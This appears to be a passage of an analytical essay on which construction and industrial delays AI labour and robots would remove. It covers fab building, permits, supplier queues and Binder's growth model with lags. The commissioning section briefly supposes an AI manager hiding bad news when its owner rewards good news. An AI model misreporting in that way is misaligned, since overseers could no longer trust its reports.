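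Six to nine months is therefore a reasonable fast estimate for building a single robot factory in China with plenty of money and official support. For dozens at once, the usual 10 to 12 months is a safer estimate, as long as the parts are available. Ramping up production after that has taken, or will take, at least another year at Shanghai, Willow Run and Fremont.

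## Which causes of delay AI labour would remove

People who consider past construction delays a poor guide to AI-driven buildout usually argue that projects ran late because human labour was scarce and error-prone, and that AI and robots would make good labour plentiful. Binder calls labour the "critical brake on physical production", but that claim concerns how much industry can produce, not how long one project takes.

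AI labour would remove some causes of delay but not others, depending on what the machines can do. AI that does only cognitive work could plan and design a fab and manage the site, but people would still have to pour the concrete and wire the building. Capable robots would do that work too.

### What contractors and consultants blame

American contractors cite worker shortages more often than any other cause of delay. In the *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) from the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, 42 percent of firms said shortages had delayed their projects. Firms also cited late or scarce electrical equipment (29 percent), owners who halted or redesigned a project (28 percent), government delays such as missing approvals (26 percent) and other late materials or equipment (26 percent). Another 26 percent reported no significant delays.

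Disputed projects show a different pattern. *Powering through Uncertainty* (2026), by HKA, a consultancy that investigates construction disputes, covers 2,410 projects in 122 countries. Design failures played a part in 40.5 percent of them and scope changes in 33.4 percent. Labour shortages stood at only 9.7 percent in an older edition of the research, according to KHL's *Disputes costing almost US$100 million per capital project*.

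Part of the difference probably comes from construction contracts, which often let a contractor claim extra time when the client changes the design, but usually not when the contractor can't find enough electricians. HKA's sample also makes projects look later than they normally are. Contractors on its data centre projects claimed extra time averaging 112 percent of the planned schedule, while the average delay in Ansar's data on ordinary data centres is 34 percent.

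Both sources count how often a cause occurs, not how long the resulting delays last. A firm that waited a week for electricians counts the same as one that waited a year for a transformer. A forecaster therefore can't use the 42 percent figure to estimate how much sooner projects would finish if labour were plentiful.

### Optimistic and dishonest estimates

In Construction Briefing's *Megaprojects*, Flyvbjerg attributes overruns to two root causes: honest optimism ("psychology") and deliberate understatement ("power"). AI would affect them differently.

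AI could remove most of the honest optimism. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, studied 44 North American plants, most of them the first of their kind. How far owners underestimated costs depended mostly on how new the technology was, how well the owner had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. Bad weather, strikes, inflation and new regulations mattered less. Owners can know the three main factors early, so an unbiased planner with good records should be able to make much better estimates. The study measured costs, but the same information would probably improve schedule estimates too.

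A more accurate estimate doesn't shorten construction, though. A factory that takes 36 months to build opens on the same day whether its planner promised 24 months or 36.

The cause of a bad estimate is easy to confuse with the cause of slow work. When builders say that unexpected rock delayed a tunnel, Flyvbjerg replies that the real cause was optimism, because tunnellers have met unexpected rock many times before. Optimism is a fair explanation of why the estimate was wrong, but hard rock takes longer to drill even if the planner expected it.

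Accurate estimates have some indirect effect on speed. An owner who knows when a building will be ready can order machines to arrive then. A company that expects a reactor to take ten years rather than five might buy solar panels and batteries instead, and have power much sooner.

Deliberate understatement would be harder to remove, because promoters would still benefit from it. A promoter could ask an AI for the shortest schedule that investors would believe. Investors could spend almost nothing to have their own AI check that schedule against the record of similar projects. It isn't clear which side would gain more. In AGC's survey, 67 percent of contractors named estimating and bidding among the areas where AI would affect their firms most, but firms can also gain from optimistic figures in their bids.

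### Design changes and poor coordination

AI that does only cognitive work should shorten design more than any other part of a project. In the disputes KHL describes, about 24 percent of projects had late design information, 24 percent had incorrect designs and 23 percent had incomplete ones. HKA says nuclear projects often run late because political pressure leads builders to start before the design is finished. AI designers could finish and check the drawings before construction starts.

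The 1981 study gives a rough idea of how much time this could save. After research and development, its plants spent an average of 14 months on defining the project, 20 on engineering, 24 on construction and 7 on start-up. If the stages didn't overlap, the total was 65 months, of which the first two, mostly office work, took 34. If AI did that work s times as fast, the total in months would be

34 ÷ s + 31

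If AI did the design work at ten times human speed, the project would take about 34 months. Even with instant design it would take 31, so cognitive AI could at most roughly halve the time. The real saving would be smaller, because stages often overlap and engineers spend part of their time waiting for test results, supplier information and decisions. AI could save less time on fabs, because only about a third of the total comes before construction in both Taiwan and the United States, according to Exyte's figures.

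Owners would still change their plans during construction. TSMC put up its second Arizona building before deciding which technology to install in it. If AI made chips and robots improve faster, owners would have more reasons to change a design halfway through. AI designers could redo the drawings in days, and robots could rebuild the affected parts without taking scarce workers from other sites, but the rebuilding would still take time.

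Many problems arise where one contractor's work meets another's. HKA's consultants report more of these problems in renewable energy, often where contractors have little experience of laying cables. An AI that managed every contractor on a site could find conflicts before they caused stoppages, but it would need data from firms that may later sue one another.

Evidence that AI is already having this effect is weak. In HKA's data, incomplete designs and scope changes were almost 10 percentage points less common on projects due to finish in 2020 or later. The average claim for extra time on those projects was 48.8 percent of the schedule, compared with about two-thirds for the whole dataset. HKA thinks new technology may have contributed but doesn't believe the industry has benefited from AI yet. Many of these projects were designed before useful AI models existed.

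### Skilled trades

Data centres are already making the shortage of skilled workers worse. Among the firms that told AGC how data centres had affected the workforce, 58 percent reported more competition for skilled workers. Of the firms trying to hire electricians, 81 percent had difficulty. A much larger buildout with human crews would run into the same shortage sooner.

Cognitive AI could relieve part of the labour shortage. Of the construction firms hiring estimators, project managers or site superintendents, 72 to 75 percent also reported difficulty filling each job. AI could do the estimators' work and much of the project managers'. It could also train new electricians or guide them through a headset, as Forethought expects. But half the firms said applicants lacked the necessary skills, certificates or licences, and workers guided by AI would still need any required licences unless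 the law changed.

Capable robots would remove the labour shortage, once there were enough of them. Taiwan's experienced, round-the-clock crews build fabs in little more than half the time American crews take, which gives some idea of how much time robots might save. Robots might be faster than Taiwanese crews, but only a limited number can work in a room at once, and the walls must be built before the room can be wired.

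Robots have not begun to ease the labour shortage. Few do industrial work yet, and 73 percent of American contractors expect to employ more people over the next year.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Robots with skilled hands would still need to know how to do the work. Cotra and Lee disagree in their debate about how AI would acquire tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers have but textbooks leave out. Lee imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine.

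Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it can work out an unfamiliar job from textbooks and experiments, doing it badly at first and then improving.

Lee accepts that companies will try, but he expects fabs to have automated most routine tasks already, leaving people to repair machines and deal with unusual problems. The difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise to America might then be the main obstacle to building fabs there.

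Forethought shares some of Lee's concern. It expects chip research to be harder to automate than software, partly because training data is hard to collect when specialists pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, often outside the AI companies.

The forecast does not require workers to disappear overnight, as they do in Lee's thought experiment. AI could watch them and ask them questions for years before replacing them. TSMC's first Arizona fab is a more realistic test. It was slow to start production even with a process copied from Taiwan, but its yields have since caught up. A lack of tacit knowledge can therefore cause serious delays without being a permanent barrier. Once one AI system had learned the work, its owner could copy it to every new fab, which is impossible with a human expert.

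Binder argues that a few jobs AI can't do wouldn't hold back growth for long. If AI did 19 of every 20 tasks, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people who had done those 19 would move to the remaining one. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if those people can do the remaining task. A former accountant could learn to carry boxes in a day, but not to repair a lithography machine.

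### Permits and lawsuits

Some of the best measurements of AI's effect on delay come from environmental reviews under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and OpenAI tested an AI agent running GPT-5 on 102 drafting tasks from 18 federal agencies (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, *DraftNEPABench*). According to OpenAI (2026), 19 experts judged that such agents could save one to five hours on each subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time.

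Other parts of the work may speed up more. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI* reports that its tools cut the time spent sorting public comments by an average of 94 percent and made research about 50 percent more efficient. These are the developer's own results from early users.

Drafting and sorting are only part of a review. Federal reviews averaged four and a half years in the 2010s. If drafting took a third of that time, a 15 percent saving on drafting would shorten a review by less than three months. AI models have improved since GPT-5, so the saving is probably larger now. But the test supplied all the relevant documents, and OpenAI warns that models may not detect when their sources are incomplete or out of date.

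Even if AI drafted documents instantly, wildlife surveys, public comment periods and officials' decisions would still take time. OpenAI expects average approval times to fall from months to weeks. That would require governments to change their procedures as well as their software.

Robots would not help settle lawsuits, and cheaper legal work would help both sides. An agency could check its review for mistakes before publishing it, and opponents could search it for mistakes within an hour.

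Binder replies that permits can slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because the work would move to a more permissive state or country. This is a good argument about robot factories, which can go almost anywhere, but a weaker one about copper mines, which companies have to build where the copper is, and power lines, which have to cross particular places.

### Suppliers' queues

Extra workers at a building site can't install a transformer that hasn't arrived. AI doing cognitive work could help the supplier increase output at its existing factory, or could redesign the project around equipment that other makers have in stock. Robots could work extra shifts at the supplier and help to build a second factory. But that factory would need machines as well as labour, and it would shorten the queue for transformers only after it had been built and had ramped up production.

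How much labour could shorten the lead time depends on how much of it is spent queueing. An engineer who develops AI models at a Samsung fab in the United States puts the lead time for an EUV lithography machine at 12 to 18 months. The engineer estimates that assembly takes four or five months, or seven to nine with installation at the fab. If these figures are right, more than half the lead time is spent waiting in the queue or for components. Plentiful labour throughout the supply chain could eventually remove most of that wait, but not the months of assembly and testing.

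So far, AI has mostly made queues longer, because demand for AI chips has outgrown ASML's expansion plans.

### Waiting for concrete, tests and wafers

Some waits would remain even if every worker and machine were available. Concrete usually takes about a month to reach full strength. Engineers run new equipment for weeks or months to expose faults that appear only with time, a process called burn-in. A wafer can take months to pass through a fab.

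But some waits that seem physically fixed can be shortened by changing the material. Meta's *AI for American-Produced Cement and Concrete* (2026) describes a concrete mix that the company designed with AI and used in part of a data centre in Minnesota. The AI learned from past mixes, proposed new ones and improved its predictions after each laboratory test. The resulting concrete reached full structural strength 43 percent faster than the original mix. ENR's *Amrize, Meta Partner on Low-Carbon Concrete for Minnesota Data Center* gives that strength as 4,000 pounds per square inch.

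If the original mix took 28 days and the new one took 43 percent less time, the wait would fall to 16 days. Twelve days is a small saving in a two-year project, especially as crews can often do other work while concrete hardens. Meta adds that engineers still have to validate a new mix in the laboratory, try it in the field and approve it. The mix is evidence that AI can shorten a physical wait by nearly half, but not that it can eliminate one.

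Wafer runs are more important for the chip loop. Suppose engineers need six rounds of experiments to bring a new production line up to standard, and each round takes three months in the fab and half a month to analyse.

| Approach | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 6 × (3 + 0.5) | 21 months |
| AI analyses each round ten times as fast | 6 × (3 + 0.05) | 18.3 months |
| AI also needs only half as many rounds | 3 × (3 + 0.05) | About 9 months |

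The time AI could save depends mainly on how far better experiments could reduce the number of rounds, because faster thinking barely helps. AI could test more changes at once or replace some trials with simulations. The Samsung engineer doubts that simulation could replace most trials, because a change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab is processing 1,000 wafers a day. Robots would barely shorten the wait, because machines already carry wafers through modern fabs.

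### Commissioning

AI should prevent many ordinary mistakes during start-up. The Construction Industry Institute's *Planning for Startup* identifies 140 barriers, in five groups: poor communication, pressure to meet the schedule, a lack of people or information, denial of possible problems, and planning that begins too late. Most of these are failures of management. An AI manager could begin planning on the first day and would have less reason to hide bad news, unless its owner rewarded it for good news. Robots could make repairs overnight.

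New technology is a harder problem. Start-up took from one to 34 months at the plants Merrow and colleagues studied, and more than half of the plants missed their production goals in the second six months of operation. The best predictors of poor performance were how new the technology was and whether the plant processed solid materials. Even good managers can't foresee everything that will go wrong with a process that hasn't run elsewhere.

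This creates a problem for forecasts in which AI speeds up industry by inventing better processes. The first plant to use each new process would be a pioneer plant, so it would risk a long start-up. AI could reduce that risk by building small trial plants first, but those take time too. New plants of familiar kinds, such as Tesla's battery factory in Shanghai, also ramp up slowly.

### Money and politics

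More than half the contractors in AGC's survey had seen at least one project other than a data centre cancelled, postponed or scaled back in the previous six months. Rising costs were the most common reason, at 34 percent, and 27 percent of firms blamed finance that was unavailable or too expensive.

Very capable AI would probably remove this problem for the facilities it needs most. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* supposes that a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does office work worth $20 to $200 an hour. Investors would then have reason to spend trillions of dollars on chip production. Other builders might find it harder to borrow and hire because they would compete with much more profitable projects.

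Money does less to shorten political delays. Residents can still oppose a data centre, and ministers can still insist on starting to build a reactor before its design is finished. Governments could also remove political obstacles, as China did for Tesla's Shanghai factory. Binder expects competition between countries to push governments to do this, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer within a few years. That makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but projects in any one place could still be delayed for several years.

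### The Samsung engineer's estimate

The Samsung engineer combines many of these causes in a forecast for fabs, which assumes that AI does all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed. The world's capacity to make advanced chips would then grow by 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year over the next two or three years, compared with the 14 percent that an industry association expects. Capacity would double in 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of 5.3. Chip production as a whole would grow by 8.4 to 9.1 percent a year instead of 7 percent.

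Capable humanoid robots wouldn't change the estimate much. Advanced fabs are already automated apart from maintenance and repair, and their owners would test robots for months before using them on a $300 million machine. The engineer also thinks better training would solve the shortage of technicians, since courses for entry-level jobs take only eight to ten weeks.

The estimate draws on more than three years of deploying AI in fabs, but the engineer calls the final figure a guess. The engineer reached it by raising present growth rates by 20 to 30 percent and did not model how each delay would change. The engineer also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, but at 65 a quarter ASML would already be making 260 a year.

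The estimate also looks low beside ASML's plans. In the earlier example, the EUV machines in use equalled five years of ASML's present output. If the company raised output by 30 percent in 2027, that year's deliveries would increase the number of machines by 26 percent, even without help from superhuman engineers. Capacity wouldn't grow quite as fast, because newer chips often need more passes through the machines, but 18 percent doesn't seem to be the maximum.

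The case against humanoids is mostly about running fabs. Robots would be more useful in building them and in expanding the suppliers.

Those who expect faster growth also dispute the engineer's wider argument. They say that companies with plentiful AI managers and robot crews could build many more fabs at the same time, and that the engineer's period of two or three years is too short to include most of the resulting growth.

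AI might also change how companies build fabs. Forethought expects anyone trying to speed up AI progress to look for faster building methods, and Meta's concrete is a modest early example. Experience with pioneer plants suggests that new methods would cause setbacks at first, but every later fab could use a method that worked.

Spending could also rise much further. 80,000 Hours imagines companies assigning hundreds of millions of AI workers to chip production. Companies can't buy more lithography machines than are made, but guaranteed orders could persuade ASML's suppliers to build factories that they would now consider too risky.

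These replies are strongest for the years after the first new supplier factories open. The engineer's view is more convincing for the first year or two, when nearly all the machines would have to come from existing factories. The estimated gain of 20 to 30 percent is little more than a guess, though.

The following ratings are judgements about each cause of delay. "Reduced" covers anything from a small saving to a large one.

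| Cause of delay | AI doing only cognitive work | With capable robots too | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic estimates | Removed, but projects take as long | Removed, but projects take as long | Contractors expect a large effect on estimating |
| Deliberate understatement | Reduced if funders check; otherwise untouched | The same | None |
| Late or faulty design | Reduced | Reduced | Fewer incomplete designs, but no clear link to AI |
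| Owners changing the design | Reduced | Reduced | Fewer scope changes, but no clear link to AI |
| Poor coordination | Reduced | Reduced | No measured effect |
| Shortage of skilled trades | Reduced | Removed, once there are enough robots | Shortages continue; few robots do industrial work |
| Tacit knowledge | Reduced | Reduced | Arizona yields now match Taiwan's, without AI replacing the staff |
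| Permits | Reduced | Reduced | Up to 15% less drafting time; 94% less time sorting comments |
| Lawsuits | Untouched | Untouched | None |
| Suppliers' queues | Reduced slightly | Reduced, after suppliers expand | AI demand has lengthened some queues |
| Physical waiting times | Reduced | Reduced | One concrete mix gained strength 43% faster |
| Commissioning | Reduced | Reduced | New plants still take a year or more to ramp |
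| Finance | Removed for very profitable projects | Removed for very profitable projects | Many projects other than data centres postponed or cancelled |
| Politics | Untouched | Untouched | None |

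## Putting delays into a growth forecast

AI planners and robot crews would shorten many delays but not remove them all, so a growth forecast has to include the delays that remain. These postpone the first extra output and slow every doubling after that. The most detailed attempt to calculate both effects is Binder's 2026 model, which begins in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

### From purchase records to a growth rate

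Binder starts with input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. An entry might show how much electricity aluminium smelters buy, or how much aluminium goes to aircraft makers. The latest detailed tables are for 2017 and cover about 400 industries. Companion data show which buildings and machines each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

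The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project US steel demand in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. That is a good record for tracing what industries need from one another, but the US economy was growing much more slowly then than one that doubles every year.

If machines do all the work, growth depends on how fast the economy's buildings and equipment can produce more of themselves. For a single industry that makes its own machines, the fastest possible growth rate is

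g = (output − inputs used up − wear) ÷ capital

Suppose an industry needs 50 cents' worth of equipment for each dollar of yearly output. Producing that dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and services and wears out 10 cents of equipment. The remaining 40 cents can become new equipment, so the industry grows at a rate of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 a year.

Binder solves the same equation for all the industries at once:

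x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x is the list of every industry's output. For each dollar of that output, A is the goods the industry uses up, D is the capital it has to replace, and B is the capital it needs. The highest g that all the industries can sustain together is called the von Neumann growth rate. Only one mix of industries can reach it. In that mix, machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent today, and construction makes up nearly 20 percent, compared with 5 percent today.

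The growth is continuous, so the doubling time in years is 0.693 ÷ g.

Binder replaces labour with two more industries, one that makes robot bodies and one that sells computing. Every other industry buys from them in proportion to the wages it used to pay. A $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers because it runs day and night. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The robot makers and data centres also need metal, buildings and electricity, so the equation includes the cost of replacing people.

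| Assumptions | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present operating hours | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| Free labour, plants running around the clock | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing at the central prices | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Robots and computing ten times as expensive | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Central prices, with mining and fossil fuels twice as capital-intensive | 0.70 | 1.0 |
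| The same, with average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment | 0.59 | 1.2 |

In every row except the first, plants run around the clock, with ordinary stops for maintenance. The last two rows also allow for poorer ores and a costlier energy supply. Switching to today's kind of solar power and batteries, or to nuclear power, would slow growth more than those two rows allow for. Even at the costs expected for 2030, the growth rate before any lags would be 0.45 to 0.50.

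A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate in the series from 0.79 to 0.46, although Binder maintains in an August 2026 article that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. The series also puts current humanoid prices in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, close to the price in the tenfold case. The central growth rate therefore depends on mass production making robots much cheaper.

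Results are similar for other rich countries. With free labour and cruder data on 45 industries, the rate is 0.39 for Germany, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France. The economists Trammell and Korinek reach the same general conclusion by another route. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even if people still did all the research.

These rates assume that the economy reinvests everything it doesn't need to run and repair its plants. Binder calculates that output would double every 20 months if the economy reinvested only half of that.

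### What a lag does to steady growth

A simple formula shows how much delay slows an economy that is already growing steadily. Let g0 be the growth rate with no delay and L the construction lag, the average time in years between committing resources to new capacity and getting output from it. The equipment that enters service today is then the product of an economy L years younger, which was smaller by a factor of e^(−g·L). So the growth rate is

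g = g0·exp(−g·L)

Because g appears on both sides of the formula, the simplest way to solve it is to guess a value, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. For a rate of 0.79 and a one-year lag, a first guess of 0.79 gives 0.36, then 0.55, 0.45 and 0.50, eventually settling at 0.49.

| Lag | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) | Unfinished capital, relative to working capital |
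|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0% |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 | 63% |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 | 111% |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 4.3 | 394% |

The last column, e^(g·L) − 1, shows how much the economy has to invest in plants that aren't operating yet, relative to plants in operation. With a two-year lag, the unfinished plants are worth more than the operating ones.

Under the formula, a fully automated economy would double every 4.3 years even with a ten-year lag, so slow construction would not keep growth near its present pace. Binder concludes that predictions of slow growth are really predictions that full automation won't happen, and the arithmetic supports this. But the formula also counts against forecasts of very fast growth. At a g0 of 0.79, an average lag of just over two months pushes the doubling time past a year.

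Binder's own calculation is more detailed and uses separate lags for structures and equipment. These are the doubling times in years, calculated from the growth rates in the series.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| About 5 weeks | 0.92 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

When both lags are six months, the result matches the simple formula. With a two-year lag for structures and almost none for equipment, the economy doubles every 1.4 years, while the formula gives 1.9. The formula overestimates the doubling time in that case because it applies the same lag to all capital, and structures are only about half of the total. A forecaster who has only one average lag can still use the formula, provided the average covers equipment as well as structures.

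A given lag slows growth by a larger proportion when growth is faster. Binder also estimates that an economy could grow at rates between 1 and 2 a year if companies redesigned production for cheap robot labour. At a g0 of 2, a six-month lag lengthens the doubling time from about 4 months to 7, an increase of three-quarters. At a g0 of 0.79, the same lag lengthens it by only a third.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a solar power system built for speed, with thin panels designed to last one year, and allows for decades of engineering progress. In the version without storage or long power lines, the energy supply could double in just over a day if materials turned into panels instantly. An average lag of less than two days nearly doubles that time. Including the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to more than a week. These figures are of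 little use for forecasting the next few years, because some of the technology is not yet in large-scale production.

### Why the lag is half the construction time

Binder counts only about half of a plant's construction time as lag, because builders use materials throughout construction. If a factory takes six months to build, the first concrete is in place for six months before it contributes to any output, while the last machine contributes almost immediately. If spending is even, the average lag is three months. The six-month lag for structures in the main results therefore corresponds to factories that take a year to build, which is longer than the three to six months Binder thinks robot crews could manage.

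The rule suits a fab's construction phase fairly well. The shell is a minority of the cost and the expensive tools arrive late, so the average dollar may be tied up for less than half the construction time. But the rule leaves out the ramp to full production, when the owner has paid for the whole plant and gets only part of its output. If production rises evenly over a year, the ramp adds another six months on average. A factory with a one-year build and a one-year ramp has a lag of about a year, rather than the six months the rule gives.

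Halving the construction time also gives the wrong opening date. A plant that takes two years to build produces nothing after one year, even if its owner spreads the spending evenly. The rule works in steady growth because plants started earlier open in the meantime, but there are few of those at the beginning of a buildout.

### The first doubling is slower

The von Neumann rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines, so Binder models the transition to that mix separately, using 71 broader industries. Binder solves for the fastest transition in which people keep consuming as much as they do now.

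Machinery and metal production double within months in this model, because the United States now makes so little machinery and metal compared with what fast growth requires. Energy takes the longest of the main industries to double, because power generation is already a large part of the economy and expanding it requires a lot of capital. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, since making anything takes energy.

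The table gives the time in years for energy output to double, with plants running around the clock.

| Share of output reinvested | Doubling | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | First | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| As much as possible | Second | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Half | First | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Half | Second | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 30 percent | First | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
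| 30 percent | Second | 2.8 | 3.2 | More than 3.3 |

With full reinvestment, a one-year lag adds 3.2 years to the first doubling and only 0.8 to the second. The first doubling is delayed more because the lags come one after another. To build more power plants, the economy needs more turbines and transformers. Making those takes more machine tools, which need factories of their own. Three successive lags would explain most of the extra 3.2 years. By the second doubling, the machine-tool and turbine factories are open and new power plants come into service all the time.

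Even in the best case, with no construction lag, full reinvestment, and plants running around the clock from the start, energy output takes 2.4 years to double. At present operating hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, again with no lag.

Even in a model whose author expects an industrial explosion, energy does not double within two years of full automation. For the whole industrial base to double in one or two years would require something the model doesn't include, such as much better technology from the start. This is less of a problem for forecasts about robots alone, because the model's robot population starts near zero, passes 20 million in about four years and doubles roughly every year once growth is steady.

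More money wouldn't help much. In a simpler version of the calculation, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13 percent, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1 percent. Investing less than a hundredth as much only slightly more than doubles the wait, because most of the growth comes from the robots' own output. Tearing down offices and shops for parts saves a few months at most.

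Binder leaves out two effects of the starting point, which could make these times too short or too long. The first plants could take longer than later ones, because investors might hesitate at first and early robot crews would still be learning. But companies will probably have built many robots and machine-tool factories before AI can do everything, which would give the economy a head start.

### Queues, permits and record times

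Binder later gave each industry its own lag, using data on how long suppliers take to make equipment rather than how long customers wait for it. The lag for a large transformer is therefore three months, even though buyers wait years for one.

Leaving suppliers' queues out of the model is reasonable for steady growth, because the model already limits each industry to the capacity it has built, and adding queues would count the same shortage twice. It is less reasonable for the first few years. The model lets a planner send every transformer to the new factories from the first day, but in reality other customers have contracts. Those customers might sell their places in the queue, as some gas turbine buyers could, but they would have to agree first. A forecaster should therefore use real lead times for the first round of plants.

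The same version assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory delay. If a permit takes a year and the owner spends little until it arrives, the wait ties up almost no capital. In steady growth, owners could apply a year early and the growth rate would hardly change. But if nobody has applied before the buildout starts, the first new plants open a year later than they would have without the wait.

In the model, robot crews work day and night, and building times match the fastest ever achieved. Binder keeps a few physical limits, such as the time concrete takes to harden and the gradual improvement of fab yields, but cuts most production cycles to about a third of their present length. The main example of best practice for factories is Tesla's Shanghai plant, but its record speed is a poor estimate of average speed.

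That optimism matters little for the long-run growth rate. If the structure lag is a year instead of six months, the doubling time in Binder's table rises by only about a month and a half. The optimism matters far more for the first doubling of energy, which takes 5.6 years instead of 4.1 if the lag across all industries is a year rather than six months. Binder's published estimate of "about four years" therefore depends on new capacity, including power plants and fabs, entering service in about six months on average.

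Fin Moorhouse of Forethought interviewed Binder about the model for the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). Grilo, who shared the episode on an online forum, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely one is. That is fair, because the model assumes a planner who always chooses the fastest route, so its results are best read as the least time a buildout would take with present methods.

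### Are chips the bottleneck?

One reader of the series objected that advanced chips might be the main obstacle. The reader argued that doubling chip production every year with present technology could be difficult, but that this was unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth overall.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that the series is about how fast an economy could grow once it has the right mix of industries. Chip production is a small part of the capital in such an economy, and a planner can make up for long lead times by building more fabs at once. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose fabs and their suppliers make up 2 percent of all capital and have a three-year lag, in an economy growing at 0.59 a year. The lag raises the capital needed for fabs and suppliers about sixfold, which raises the economy's total capital needs by about a tenth and would slow growth by a little less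 than a tenth.

The reader still questioned whether any amount of spending could expand such a complicated industry fast enough, given its long lead times, and added that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling rather than the first. Another reader pointed out that the answer could differ between the most advanced chips, which need EUV machines, and older ones, which are easier to make.

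Binder also admitted that the model might miss a chip bottleneck, because the data group chipmaking into a larger industry. This weakness is important because, with only 71 industries, the model can treat a factory that assembles electronics as if it could make advanced chips. It also has no separate limit for ASML, whose planned growth of about 30 percent a year is far below what yearly doubling would require.

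The outcome depends most on how many chips the robots and AI workers need. At 130 workers per server, replacing 130 million people would take a million servers containing eight million H100s, four to eight times as many as TSMC made in 2024. Chipmakers could probably supply that within a few years, especially as newer chips are more powerful. But the number of workers per server rests on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If AI workers needed 100 times as much computing, the same workforce would require 800 million chips, and chip production would limit the rest of the buildout. Binder accepts that very inefficient AI could greatly slow growth, but expects falling computing costs to fix the problem fairly quickly.

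The reader's concern is therefore stronger for the early years than for the long run. It is strongest for the chip loop, which can't grow without more advanced chips. A robot loop could expand for a while by giving the available chips to the most useful robots.

### Fitting a fab into two years

For a single fab, a forecaster can simply add up the stages:

22 months to build + 12 months to ramp + 3 months for a wafer to pass through = 37 months

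The building time is close to the average for fabs finished between 1990 and 2020, and the ramp time is at the fast end of recent experience. The last three months are the time it takes wafers that enter the fab when it reaches full volume to come out as chips. The sum leaves out permits and design and assumes the machines arrive on time.

AI would have to cut the 37 months by 13, or about a third, to get full output within 24 months, and by 25, or about two-thirds, to get it within 12 months. If the three months for a wafer can't shrink, the other stages would have to shrink by 38 percent for the two-year target and 74 percent for the one-year target.

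Evidence from existing fabs makes cutting the schedule by a third plausible. Builders in Taiwan finish construction in little more than half the time American builders take, and AI might need fewer rounds of testing to raise yields. Cutting the schedule by two-thirds, to one year, would require large savings in both construction and the production ramp. Even if AI halved construction time to 11 months, only one month would remain for everything after construction.

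Other estimates make the targets harder to meet. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, the Samsung engineer who expects AI to speed up chipmaking only modestly estimates that building a fab takes two to four years and reaching good yields takes another one to two. The midpoints of those ranges add up to 54 months. Finishing in 24 months would require cutting that time by more than half, and finishing in 12 would require cutting it by more than three-quarters.

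The first fab begun after AI arrives would reach full output in 37 months, with 22 months for construction, 12 for ramp and three to make a wafer. The growth formula uses a lag of 20 months, which is half the construction and ramp time plus the full three months for the wafer. This lag measures how much the wait slows growth once many fabs are under construction. If all capital had that lag, the economy would double about every 1.7 years, even though each fab would still take more than three years to reach full output.

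### When twenty things have to arrive on time

A loop can't run until all its essential inputs are available. Suppose that it needs 20, such as reducers, transformers and EUV machines, and that each has an 80 percent chance of arriving on schedule. If the delays are independent, the chance that all 20 arrive on time is

0.8^20 = 0.012

or about 1 percent. For an even chance of success, each input would need to be 97 percent reliable. An AI manager that halved every risk of delay would raise the reliability of each input to 90 percent, but the chance that everything arrived on time would still be only 12 percent.

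This calculation is too pessimistic for most real projects because it assumes that delays are independent and that nothing can be done about a late input.

| Assumption about the 20 inputs | Chance that none holds up the loop |
|---|---|
| Independent, each 80% likely to be on time | 1% |
| Good and bad conditions equally likely; each input is 95% reliable in good conditions and 65% in bad | 18% |
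| Independent, with spare stock that covers half of all delays | 12% |
| Independent, with spare stock that covers nine in ten delays | 67% |
| Each input has two independent sources | 44% |
| Seventeen inputs have two sources and three have only one | 26% |
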